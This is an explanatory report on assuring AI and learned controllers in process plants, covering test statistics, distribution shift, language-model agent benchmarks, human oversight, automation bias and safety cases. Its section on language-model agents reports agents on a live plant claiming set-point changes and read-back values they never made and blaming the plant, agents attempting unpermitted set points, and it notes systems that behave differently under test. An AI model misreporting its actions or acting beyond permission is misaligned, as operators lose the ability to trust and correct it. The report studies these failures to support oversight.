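Suppose a system has a probability p of failing dangerously in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising for a system this bad, and engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true probability is lower. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

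n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table rounds n up and assumes that each trial is a simulated emergency lasting two hours.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free trials | Time at two hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | Nearly 7 years |

These probabilities are the upper limits for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, although a SIL also requires evidence about how the developers built the system. One failure raises the number of trials needed for the first probability from 299 to 473, provided the engineers leave the system unchanged. If they repair it, the count starts again because the repaired system is a new one.

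For a controller that runs continuously, the evidence is measured in failure-free hours instead of trials. With a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5 per cent when t is about 3/λ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers would need about 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years. IEC 61511 lets designers assume a rate this low even for an ordinary control system, but no lower. An 840-hour trial without a dangerous failure, the length of the first trial at Yokkaichi, would rule out only rates above about 31 dangerous failures a year.

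The formula also depends on the trials resembling real use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that testers must choose cases at random from the conditions the system will meet, reproduce those conditions accurately, and have a reliable way to tell whether each run passed. If engineers instead choose 299 emergencies because they find them interesting, the tests may be excellent for finding faults, but they don't support the 1 in 100 claim.

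### The case against relying on tests

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could never establish the reliability that the most critical software needs. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.1 million years to see it fail once, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at the same time.

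Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also rejected two apparent shortcuts. The first was to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but for six experimental programs, finding just the last fault that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second was to combine the outputs of several separately written programs by vote. In an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

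Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, they derived

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 840 clean hours, the chance of another 840 is one half, and the chance of a full year without failure is about 9 per cent. They also found that repairs bring diminishing returns, because the faults that appear often are the first to go. In one military-style command and control system, testers had to run the software nearly 12 times as long to make it less than four times as reliable.

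Testing is still useful despite these results, because most industrial targets are much less strict than one in a billion. It can readily support a claim of a 1 in 100 chance of failure per demand. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and denied having set a universal limit, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence its developers can collect. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

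### Between the test points

A beam that holds 100 kN without damage will almost certainly hold 60 kN, so one test covers every smaller load. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of inputs, so passing a test at one value doesn't guarantee that it will pass at the next.

Learned models have the same problem. The National Academies note that their safety depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input halfway between two training examples should produce a response roughly halfway between theirs. This is hard to ensure with some machine learning methods. The tank's controller might respond correctly at 80.0 and 80.4 °C but open the steam valve fully at 80.2 °C if the steam pressure was low.

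Engineers can't test every combination of inputs. With 20 inputs and only ten values for each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, which would take more than 3 million years to test at a million tests a second. Random testing needs far fewer trials, but it only estimates the overall share of cases that fail. After 299 trials without a failure, engineers know that dangerous states are probably rare, but they don't know which states are dangerous.

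### What can replace some of the testing

The 50:50 result assumes an observer who knows nothing about the system, but engineers usually know a lot. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results. They are weak because someone has to state their earlier belief as a probability, and an engineer who states it with enough confidence can reach almost any conclusion.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this problem. The engineer states only part of their belief, for example that there is an 80 per cent chance of a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The method then uses the complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and gives the worst answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains this approach for self-driving cars. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends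 it to worst-case predictions of future operation without failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the gain from failure-free testing as about tenfold. If engineers are 95 per cent confident that a program has no faults and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, they can expect another 10,000 hours without failure. The chance of this is about 96 per cent, even if any fault has the least favourable failure rate. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the engineers' confidence before the test. If they had started out only 50 per cent confident, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

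The tenfold gain also lets confidence build during use. A test of 10,000 hours could justify the first 100,000 hours of operation across several sites, and that experience could justify the next period. This works only if the software and its surroundings stay the same. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that early users face more risk, but argue that risk can still be tolerable.

It is hard to justify 95 per cent confidence in a learned model. In conventional software, that confidence comes from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for machine learning. They would seek the strongest assurance for simpler guards around the model. A clamp consisting of a few lines of code could well deserve 95 per cent confidence.

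Bayesian methods also tend to assume that tests are independent, but ten thousand runs from the same few starting states are closer to a few tests than to ten thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that without this assumption, conservative confidence in a system rises as it passes more tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. One reason, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), is that a cautious assessor can read a long run of successes as a sign that the system is not quite good enough. Repeating the same test then adds very little, and engineers would do better to look for evidence that the tests differ.

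Fast simulation can shorten the test. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. A controller that acts every five minutes would make about 3.6 million decisions in 34 years. If a simulator needed a tenth of a second for each, the test would take a little over four days. Littlewood and Strigini agree that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but point out that confidence in the result then depends on the test equipment and on the rule that decides which runs passed. The test can show only that the controller would survive 34 years of simulated operation, and the real system may behave differently.

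Rare-event simulation saves even more time by starting new runs from states that are already partway to an accident. Suppose the tank passes 90 °C on one simulated day in 20, goes on to 100 °C in one of 50 such cases, and reaches 105 °C in one of 100 of those. The chance of reaching 105 °C is then 1 in 100,000 per day, and engineers would have to simulate about 10 million days to see it happen 100 times. Instead, they can save the states at 90 °C and start new runs from there, then do the same at 100 °C. About 17,000 runs would give them 100 examples of each step. The method assumes that the saved states are typical and that the simulator includes every important route to 105 °C. If the simulator leaves out sticking thermometers, for example, accidents caused by them will never appear in the runs.

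Formal verification can cover the gaps between test points because it uses mathematical proof to check every input in a range. For a small controller with two or three inputs, engineers might prove that the set point never exceeds 85 °C. According to the National Academies, existing methods cover only restricted kinds of disturbance and don't scale to large neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini raise the more basic limitation that a proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings. A proof that a storage tank can't overflow is of little use if it assumes the level gauge is correct and the gauge is stuck.

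Engineers can also prove the wrong property. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written programs for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run much industrial equipment. One program had to hand a workpiece to a receiver. It waited for the receiver to confirm delivery before letting go, but the receiver could confirm only after the release, so nothing moved. The program still passed its check because the AI had made the same mistake in the properties used to check it.

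### When the plant differs from the test

All these methods rely on future conditions resembling the test conditions. A coagulant controller might set a badly wrong dose in 40 per cent of cases when the river is very muddy, and never otherwise. If very muddy water makes up 1 per cent of the tests, the overall failure probability is 0.4 per cent, and the controller has about a 30 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100 would be true for that mix of conditions, but during a spring flood, when all the water is very muddy, the controller would fail 40 per cent of the time.

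This problem is called distribution shift, and the National Academies describe three ways it can arise: the training data miss some of the conditions, the data come from a simulator that differs from reality, or rare cases become common, as with the muddy river. A learned controller can also cause it. If the old controller always kept the tank near 80 °C and the new one prefers 84, the new controller's own decisions move the plant away from the conditions in the data used to justify it. More tests under the old conditions don't help, so engineers have to record which conditions the tests covered, watch for departures from them, and treat the failure estimate as void when one occurs.

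Volkswagen's diesel cars are an extreme example of a system that behaved differently in testing and in use. The company's engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as speed, steering wheel position and air pressure. The emission controls worked fully during the test, but on the road the software reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

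Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in Volkswagen's emissions by fitting portable analysers to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it. Volkswagen's engineers used conventional software to cheat on purpose, but a learned controller could behave differently under test without anyone intending it. For example, simulated readings may have no noise and arrive exactly every ten seconds, and a model trained partly on simulations could come to depend on that pattern. Testers can make this less likely by adding realistic noise and delays. Unannounced measurements in normal service, like the independent sampling of a plant's releases, can catch what the tests miss.

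### How language-model agents perform

Most of the recent tests of language models on industrial tasks were run only in simulators. In the main part of PLCWorld, Kim and colleagues asked six models to write control programs for 100 tasks and ran the programs in a simulated plant under 473 combinations of task and conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 per cent of easy cases but only 24.5 per cent of hard ones, in which independent jobs had to share equipment. In the hard cases, its programs broke a safety rule in 65 per cent of runs that involved moving machinery into position and 32 per cent of runs that involved handling materials.

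Among GPT-5.5's programs that passed a check of their format and connections, 37 per cent of cases still ended in failure or a safety violation when run. A program might close a gripper, wait a fixed time and raise the lift, leaving the workpiece behind whenever the gripper was slow. Four workflows that added checking and repair did not consistently improve the results. Current agents may do much better, because the models in the main comparison had a single attempt with no tools or feedback, and GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6-Astra that Yang and Wang tested.

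Simulation can test how well AI agents choose actions during a fault. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated an acetone plant under 20 combinations of faults. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Agents built on three small language models, with each action checked before it was carried out, reduced this to between five and eight. In four scenarios, no single action the study examined could have kept the plant running, so five stops is close to the best possible.

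The type of check made a large difference for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no check, 7 with fixed rules, and 15 when another language model judged its actions. Another check tested each action on an exact copy of the simulated plant before allowing it. No simulator would match a real plant that closely, so this check would probably do worse in practice.

An agent can also be good at one part of a job and bad at another. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let a language model choose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. When the column had to reach a new target under unusual conditions, the agent's accumulated error was at most about 36 per cent of a standard controller's. When the column had to hold steady against a disturbance, the agent's error was about ten times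 larger. An average over both tasks would have hidden this difference. In one group of ten runs, the agent abandoned its product specification six times, and adding one line to its instructions reduced that to zero. A test result therefore applies to the exact instructions as well as to the model.

Older results are a poor guide to current models. Patel and Zhou (2025) introduced a set of more than 140 maintenance questions in *AssetOpsBench*. The best model on the published leaderboard, GPT-4.1, completed about 65 per cent of them, according to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026). *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) includes physical experiments, but only on slow laboratory equipment.

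The most realistic of these tests used a working air-handling plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. Joo and Kim (*Narrow and Deep*, 2026) first tested four models on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. With only the names and units of the readings, the models avoided the most tempting mistake 60.5 per cent of the time. A written description of the plant raised this to 80.2 per cent. Joo and Kim then let agents change one set point on the live plant, while a fixed safety layer checked every command.

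The agents brought the humidity or temperature into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. The safety layer refused 25 of their 61 commands, 15 of them because they named a set point that the agent had no permission to change. Joo and Kim had deliberately not told the agents which set point they could use, so the refusals are less serious than they seem. Even if none of the 14 runs did harm, the formula for clean trials rules out only a harm probability above about 19 per cent per run.

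The agents' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, they reported set point changes that they had not made. In one, the agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values it said it had read back from the plant. When it noticed that the set point had not moved, it said the plant was at fault. The command log showed the error, but an operator who had only the agent's messages would have believed that it was adjusting the temperature.

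## What human supervisors can catch and correct

The command log in Joo and Kim's test could reveal the agent's false reports, but only to someone who thought to check it. Even with a competent operator on every shift, a plant's staff can miss an AI's mistakes because they have no reason to look in the right place.

In an advisory system, a human in the loop must approve each action. Under limited control, a human on the loop watches and steps in if necessary. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI, although it may not suit systems that must decide quickly. For more critical uses, Adelard describes a stricter arrangement called human in command, in which the AI acts only when someone asks it to perform a specific task.

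### From noticing to confirming

To correct an AI error, a supervisor has to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked. Suppose the learned controller on the heated tank lets the temperature climb too high. The operator sees the reading rise, works out that the controller, not a jammed valve, is responsible, decides to switch to the conventional controller, makes the switch, and watches until the temperature falls.

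If the operator gets each of these steps right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 77 per cent of the time. To match HSE's typical assumption of one failure in ten, each step would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

Learned models make the first two steps harder. Adelard says some AI errors have no visible symptoms, because a wrong output can be very plausible. It therefore wants operators to challenge the AI whenever they feel uneasy, even if the investigation finds no fault. Diagnosis is difficult because nobody can trace a bad command to a faulty line of code. Adelard separates controlling an incident, which means stopping further harm, from correcting its cause. The operator may not need a full diagnosis to control an incident, and can often switch off an AI long before anyone knows why it went wrong.

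### A budget of twelve minutes

Suppose a learned controller makes a mistake that will bring the plant to a dangerous limit in 12 minutes. The alarm sounds after 4 minutes. The operator needs 5 minutes to diagnose the problem and 2 minutes to act, so they finish at minute 11. If the operator is helping a colleague and starts two minutes late, they finish at minute 13, after the plant has reached the limit.

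Even without a delay, this budget is too tight. Diagnosis takes 5 minutes on average, and if the time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, it will exceed the available 6 minutes in about 25 per cent of cases. An alarm one minute earlier would reduce that to about 9 per cent. The budget also leaves no time for the plant to respond. If the temperature keeps rising for two minutes after the steam stops, the operator will typically be too late. There is also no time for a second attempt if the first action is wrong.

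Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that IEC 61511 requires companies to include the operator's role when they design, analyse and validate safety systems. It warns that a late or incorrect response can itself trigger an incident. In the earlier reactor example, the operator had a 10 per cent chance of missing the alarm, and the expected frequency of a burst was 0.5 per million years of operation. If the operator has a 25 per cent chance of responding too late, the frequency rises to 1.25 per million years, above the company's target of one.

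The operator could save most of the time by stopping the AI first and diagnosing the fault afterwards. If the alarm sounds at minute 4 and stopping the AI takes 2 minutes, the plant would be under conventional control by minute 6. This works only if the conventional controller is safe whatever the cause of the fault. If a thermometer has stuck, for example, the conventional controller will receive the same wrong reading.

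### When there is time but no alarm

Someone reviewing a tolerance or a release limit has days or weeks, and can easily spare the two minutes that an operator cannot. The hard part is the first step, noticing the error, because a wrong number can look exactly like a right one. In the river example, a model overestimated the low flow and produced a permit limit of 5.3 mg/L instead of 4.5. The permit's arithmetic was correct, so a reviewer could find the mistake only with separate evidence about the river, such as an old flow record or measurements taken during a drought. An engineer signing off a design also needs separate evidence to find this kind of mistake.

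Reviewers also have to stay alert through long runs of safe recommendations. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a year, of which ten are unsafe. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the unsafe ones lets two through. If the reviewer comes to trust the model and catches only 50 per cent, five get through, although the model has not changed.

This effect can cancel an improvement in the model. If a new version makes only two unsafe recommendations a year and the reviewer stops checking as a result, both reach the plant. That is as many as got through when a careful reviewer checked the old model's recommendations.

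### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), written long before plants used learned models, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to make sure the automation is working. Studies of attention had shown that even motivated people can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the person can judge only whether its decision seems acceptable.

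Her second point was that operators who rarely control a process by hand lose the ability to do it smoothly, yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened and the task is hardest. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator called in by an alarm at minute 4 can't do this. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

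An experiment with a simulated control room gives some support to the argument about skill. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave engineering students software that helped them deal with faults. Students who still carried out the repair steps themselves got better at stabilising the system by hand. After two hours with a version that carried out the steps for them, students did slightly worse by hand than they had at the start, although they could still diagnose faults as well as before. Over such a short time, the result mainly reflects missed practice, and it doesn't measure how much skill an experienced operator would lose over several years.

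### Following wrong advice

The main purpose of that experiment was to study automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount evidence against it. This bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because no alarm sounded.

Manzey and colleagues had 56 students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, chosen because it makes demands similar to those of a control room. When something broke, the students had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Fourteen worked unaided, and the other 42 had software that diagnosed each fault. The researchers told the 42 that the software was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis. The software then gave 18 correct diagnoses and one wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, whereas 13 of the 14 who worked unaided identified that fault correctly.

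Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted the software. But they spent no more time on the readings than usual, while the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. A log showing that a reviewer opened every document is therefore poor evidence of a real review.

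The software still helped overall. Students who used it diagnosed almost all the ordinary faults correctly, compared with about 91 per cent for the unaided group. On these figures, people with the software would make fewer mistakes unless it was wrong more than about one time in five. But nearly all of their remaining mistakes would be repeats of the software's, so a safety calculation should not treat the person as an independent check.

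Experience reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, probably more often than a hospital would accept from a real product.

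Other recent experiments found much lower rates of people following wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed it in 9 per cent of trials and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9 per cent. Both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and rejecting good advice is also a problem if the AI is usually right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent, and a wrong answer into a right one in 29. The 560 assessments include those where the advice was good, so the error rate among experts who received bad advice must have been higher than 7 per cent.

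Participants in both experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the students saw the software's diagnosis as soon as the alarm went off. This may explain part of the difference. Motivation may also play a part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did work that matched their real jobs, though the radiologists are an important exception. Because the results vary so much, a plant will have to measure its reviewers' catch rate rather than take it from the literature.

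### Too many alarms

An operator may also miss an error because of too many warnings. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The outlet valve of a process vessel was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel until it overflowed through the relief system towards the flare, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the storm began to disrupt the plant, about 20 tonnes of escaped hydrocarbons exploded. HSE's investigation found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. The explosion injured 26 people and caused about £48 million of damage.

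No one can go through the five steps in 2.4 seconds. HSE criticised the number of alarms, their poor prioritisation, and displays that gave operators no overview of what was happening. The plant had no AI, but one that helped sort the alarms could have been useful, provided it did not hide the important ones.

AI can also add to operators' workload. CISA and its partner agencies warn that false alarms from an AI distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. They advise owners to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events. For example, a model that checks a plant every hour and wrongly raises an alarm in 1 per cent of its checks raises about 88 false alarms a year. If the plant has five real problems in that year and the model detects them all, only about 5 per cent of its alarms are real, and operators will soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

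### Control-room experiments with AI advice

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups. The first had an ordinary alarm list, the second had prioritised alarms, and the third also had procedures on screen. The fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected the fault early, explained its possible consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the plant's current state.

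The AI helped with two simpler faults, both affecting the pressure in a storage tank. Participants who had it reacted and recovered faster than the third group, and fewer alarms went off. In the third scenario, the reactor was in danger of overheating and alarms flooded in. The AI group acknowledged more alarms, but its error rate and the consequences for the plant were not significantly better. Prioritising the alarms, a much simpler measure, significantly reduced errors in this scenario. With just over 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the AI, but it gives no reason to rely on AI advice in an alarm flood.

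In an earlier paper on the same simulated plant, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 people with and without AI support. Those with the AI reacted faster and reported a lower workload, but their questionnaires indicated lower situational awareness, meaning a weaker grasp of what was going on in the plant. (The paper's abstract reports an increase in awareness, which does not match its comparison of the two groups.) Eye tracking showed that people with the AI looked more at its suggestions than at the written procedure. The plant ended up in about the same condition with or without the AI.

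Results from nuclear power are more favourable. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for an abnormal event. The system reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25 per cent.

None of these results shows what operators would do if the AI were wrong. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and measured participants' mistakes by how far they departed from them. The lower situational awareness is therefore a warning sign, because people who understand less about the plant are less likely to notice bad advice. A useful next experiment would be to give experienced operators wrong advice during an alarm flood.

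### The joint guidance of December 2025

In their joint guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. When an AI changes the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person must intervene, such as when a safety threshold is crossed, a separate sensor disagrees or the plant changes state.

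Asking an operator to approve a range of values is more practical than asking them to approve every decision. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 144 decisions in a 12-hour shift, and approving them at one minute each would take almost two and a half hours. The operator could instead approve a range for the shift, such as 79 to 81 °C, and review any request to go outside it. Supervision would then be on-the-loop within the range and in-the-loop for those requests.

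The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Their main reason is that these models can produce plausible but false information. Language models have improved greatly since December 2025, but in 2026 Joo and Kim's agents were still reporting actions they had not taken. The agencies also recommend logging an AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from an operator's.

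Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger the switch, and their emergency procedures should include ways to bypass or replace it. Manual control requires someone who can still run the process by hand, and the agencies warn that relying on AI may erode this skill.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for response times, catch rates or hours of practice, so a company could claim to follow it by putting an "approve" button on a screen. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, by contrast, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

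### Can oversight be more than a formality?

Critics argue that a person who has approved hundreds of good recommendations will approve the bad one too, and is mainly there to take the blame. The experiments on automation bias partly support them. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore help less than expected. In the example with ten unsafe recommendations, two got through. A second reviewer who independently caught 80 per cent would reduce that to 0.4 on average, but one who trusted the same model might miss both.

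*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, looks for causes of automation bias in technical design and organisations as well as in users. This suggests that companies should change the job instead of just telling people to be careful.

Giving operators clear authority to stop the AI is the cheapest change. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they could switch off an AI whose actions surprised them. In the 12-minute example, a two-minute call would use up the whole margin. The company should tell operators to stop the AI first and explain later, and should not penalise them if the AI turns out to have been right. The agencies add that supplier contracts should specify when AI features can be switched off and leave that control with the operator. Unnecessary stops will waste some energy or product, which is usually acceptable if the fallback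 is safe.

Operators also need information that does not come from the AI. The agencies suggest training staff to check its outputs against alternative sensors, such as a separate temperature or vibration gauge, or against their own senses. An operator who hears a pump running knows it hasn't stopped, even if the screen shows that it has. A test copy of the system can help operators judge actions whose effects are hard to predict. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes a simulated power grid control room with one console for the grid and another for studying possible solutions before applying one. But if the AI and the test copy share a faulty sensor or model, the test will repeat the AI's mistake instead of revealing it.

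Regular manual practice can preserve the skill operators need to take over. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, where that is impractical, training them on a simulator. Simulators let people practise emergencies, but as she pointed out, no one can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Practice on the real plant also tests whether manual control still works as a fallback. At a plant like Yokkaichi, losing part of the steam saving for a few hours would be a modest sacrifice to find out whether the operators can still manage the valves.

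Planted errors may be the most useful remedy, because they both train people and test them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a similar life-support simulation with 24 students. They told all the students that the software might fail, but only half saw it miss faults during training. When the software first missed a fault after training, 80 per cent of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen it fail.

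The benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. When the software later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the opposite pattern: people who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful between alarms. A company should therefore plant every kind of error it wants people to catch. The groups were very small, but the results agree with a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which software failures affected people more strongly than a run of correct advice did.

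In the review example, the company could add 20 flawed recommendations to the year's 1,000. If the reviewer caught only ten, that would be good evidence of a problem, because a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of errors would do that badly in only about one in 400 such tests. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as real ones, or the test will overstate the reviewer's catch rate. Someone must also stop any that the reviewer approves from reaching the plant. The company can then use the measured catch rate in its risk calculation instead of assuming one.

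Workload affects how well supervisors catch and correct AI errors. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Rejecting a recommendation should therefore take no more clicks or paperwork than accepting it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure led to larger errors when experts followed bad advice, but it did not make them follow it more often.

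Reviewing some recommendations carefully can be safer than reviewing all of them badly. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, ten of them unsafe, and a fixed rule selects 200 for review, for example because they fall outside the usual range. If those 200 include nine of the unsafe ones and the reviewer has time to catch 80 per cent of the nine, about 2.8 unsafe recommendations would get through, including the one the rule did not select. An overloaded reviewer who reads all 1,000 and catches half of the unsafe ones would let five through. The AI should not choose which recommendations to send for review, because its confidence may be highest for the ones that are wrong.

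Experts disagree about the value of AI explanations. The agencies encourage operators to request clear documentation of how an AI reached its output, but call it an open question whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. Adelard is more sceptical and says current AI can't meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output, although simple models such as decision trees are easier to follow. Explanations might even make matters worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language could make advice seem more certain than it is, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test this directly.

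An explanation is most useful when it gives the operator something to check. The operator has to take "I raised the feed because conditions are favourable" on trust, but can check "I raised the feed because gauge 7 fell to 3.1 bar at 10:02" by comparing gauge 7 with the one next to it. The operator can then find out whether the pressure really fell, even if the explanation misrepresents how the model reached its decision.

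## The safety case and its upkeep after changes

Drills with planted errors test how well operators catch mistakes, but a plant owner must also show that the safeguards together make the AI safe enough to use. Owners usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to disasters including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988.

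### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the trip closes the valve within two minutes". Evidence is a record relevant to the claim, such as the results of 300 tests. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Even 300 tests are weak evidence that a valve will close against full water pressure if they were run on an empty pipe. Engineers can easily leave the argument out because the connection between the evidence and the claim seems obvious.

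Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests directly on evidence, and often draw the result as a tree. Hawkins would use the main tree only to show how the system controls each hazard. Separate confidence arguments would cover the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the testers' qualifications, and an operational argument would cover anything staff must keep doing, such as maintenance. If everything is in one tree, a reader may have to search through details such as training certificates to find out what prevents an accident.

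### A safety case for chlorine dosing

Suppose a learned controller doses chlorine at a waterworks (all the figures are invented). Some of the chlorine reacts with impurities in the water, and engineers call this amount the demand. The rest, called the residual, keeps killing germs in the pipes:

residual = dose − demand

Water leaving the works should have a residual between 0.2 and 1.0 mg/L. The controller predicts the demand from the river's temperature and turbidity (cloudiness), then adds 0.6 mg/L to that prediction. The prediction can therefore be wrong by up to 0.4 mg/L in either direction before the residual falls outside this range.

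The top claim is that version 1.0 of the controller is acceptably safe for dosing chlorine at this works, within its operating envelope. "Acceptably safe" must be defined, and here it means that unacceptable water reaches the town no more than once in 500 years. The envelope covers river water between 4 and 22 °C with turbidity up to 5 units. In these conditions, chlorine demand has always been between 0.4 and 1.0 mg/L.

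A clamp keeps the dose between 1.0 and 1.6 mg/L, but this doesn't establish the claim. The lowest dose leaves no residual when chlorine demand is highest, and the highest dose leaves 1.2 mg/L when demand is lowest. The case therefore relies mostly on a trip with its own chlorine analyser. The analyser measures the water 10 minutes after dosing and takes 5 minutes to confirm a bad reading, and the outlet valve takes 2 minutes to close. Water spends 40 minutes in the tank, so the badly dosed water is 23 minutes from the outlet when the valve closes. A reservoir can supply the town for six hours while the works is shut.

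If the controller makes a dangerous dosing error once a year, the trip fails once in 100 demands, and operators miss one in ten alarms from a second analyser, unacceptable water gets through once in 1,000 years. The table shows the support for these figures.

| Part of the case | Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating envelope | The conventional controller takes over outside it | Tests at each limit | A new pollutant could raise demand without changing temperature or turbidity |
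| Too little or too much chlorine | The trip fails less than once in 100 demands | 300 random trials without a failure | The trials used a clean analyser |
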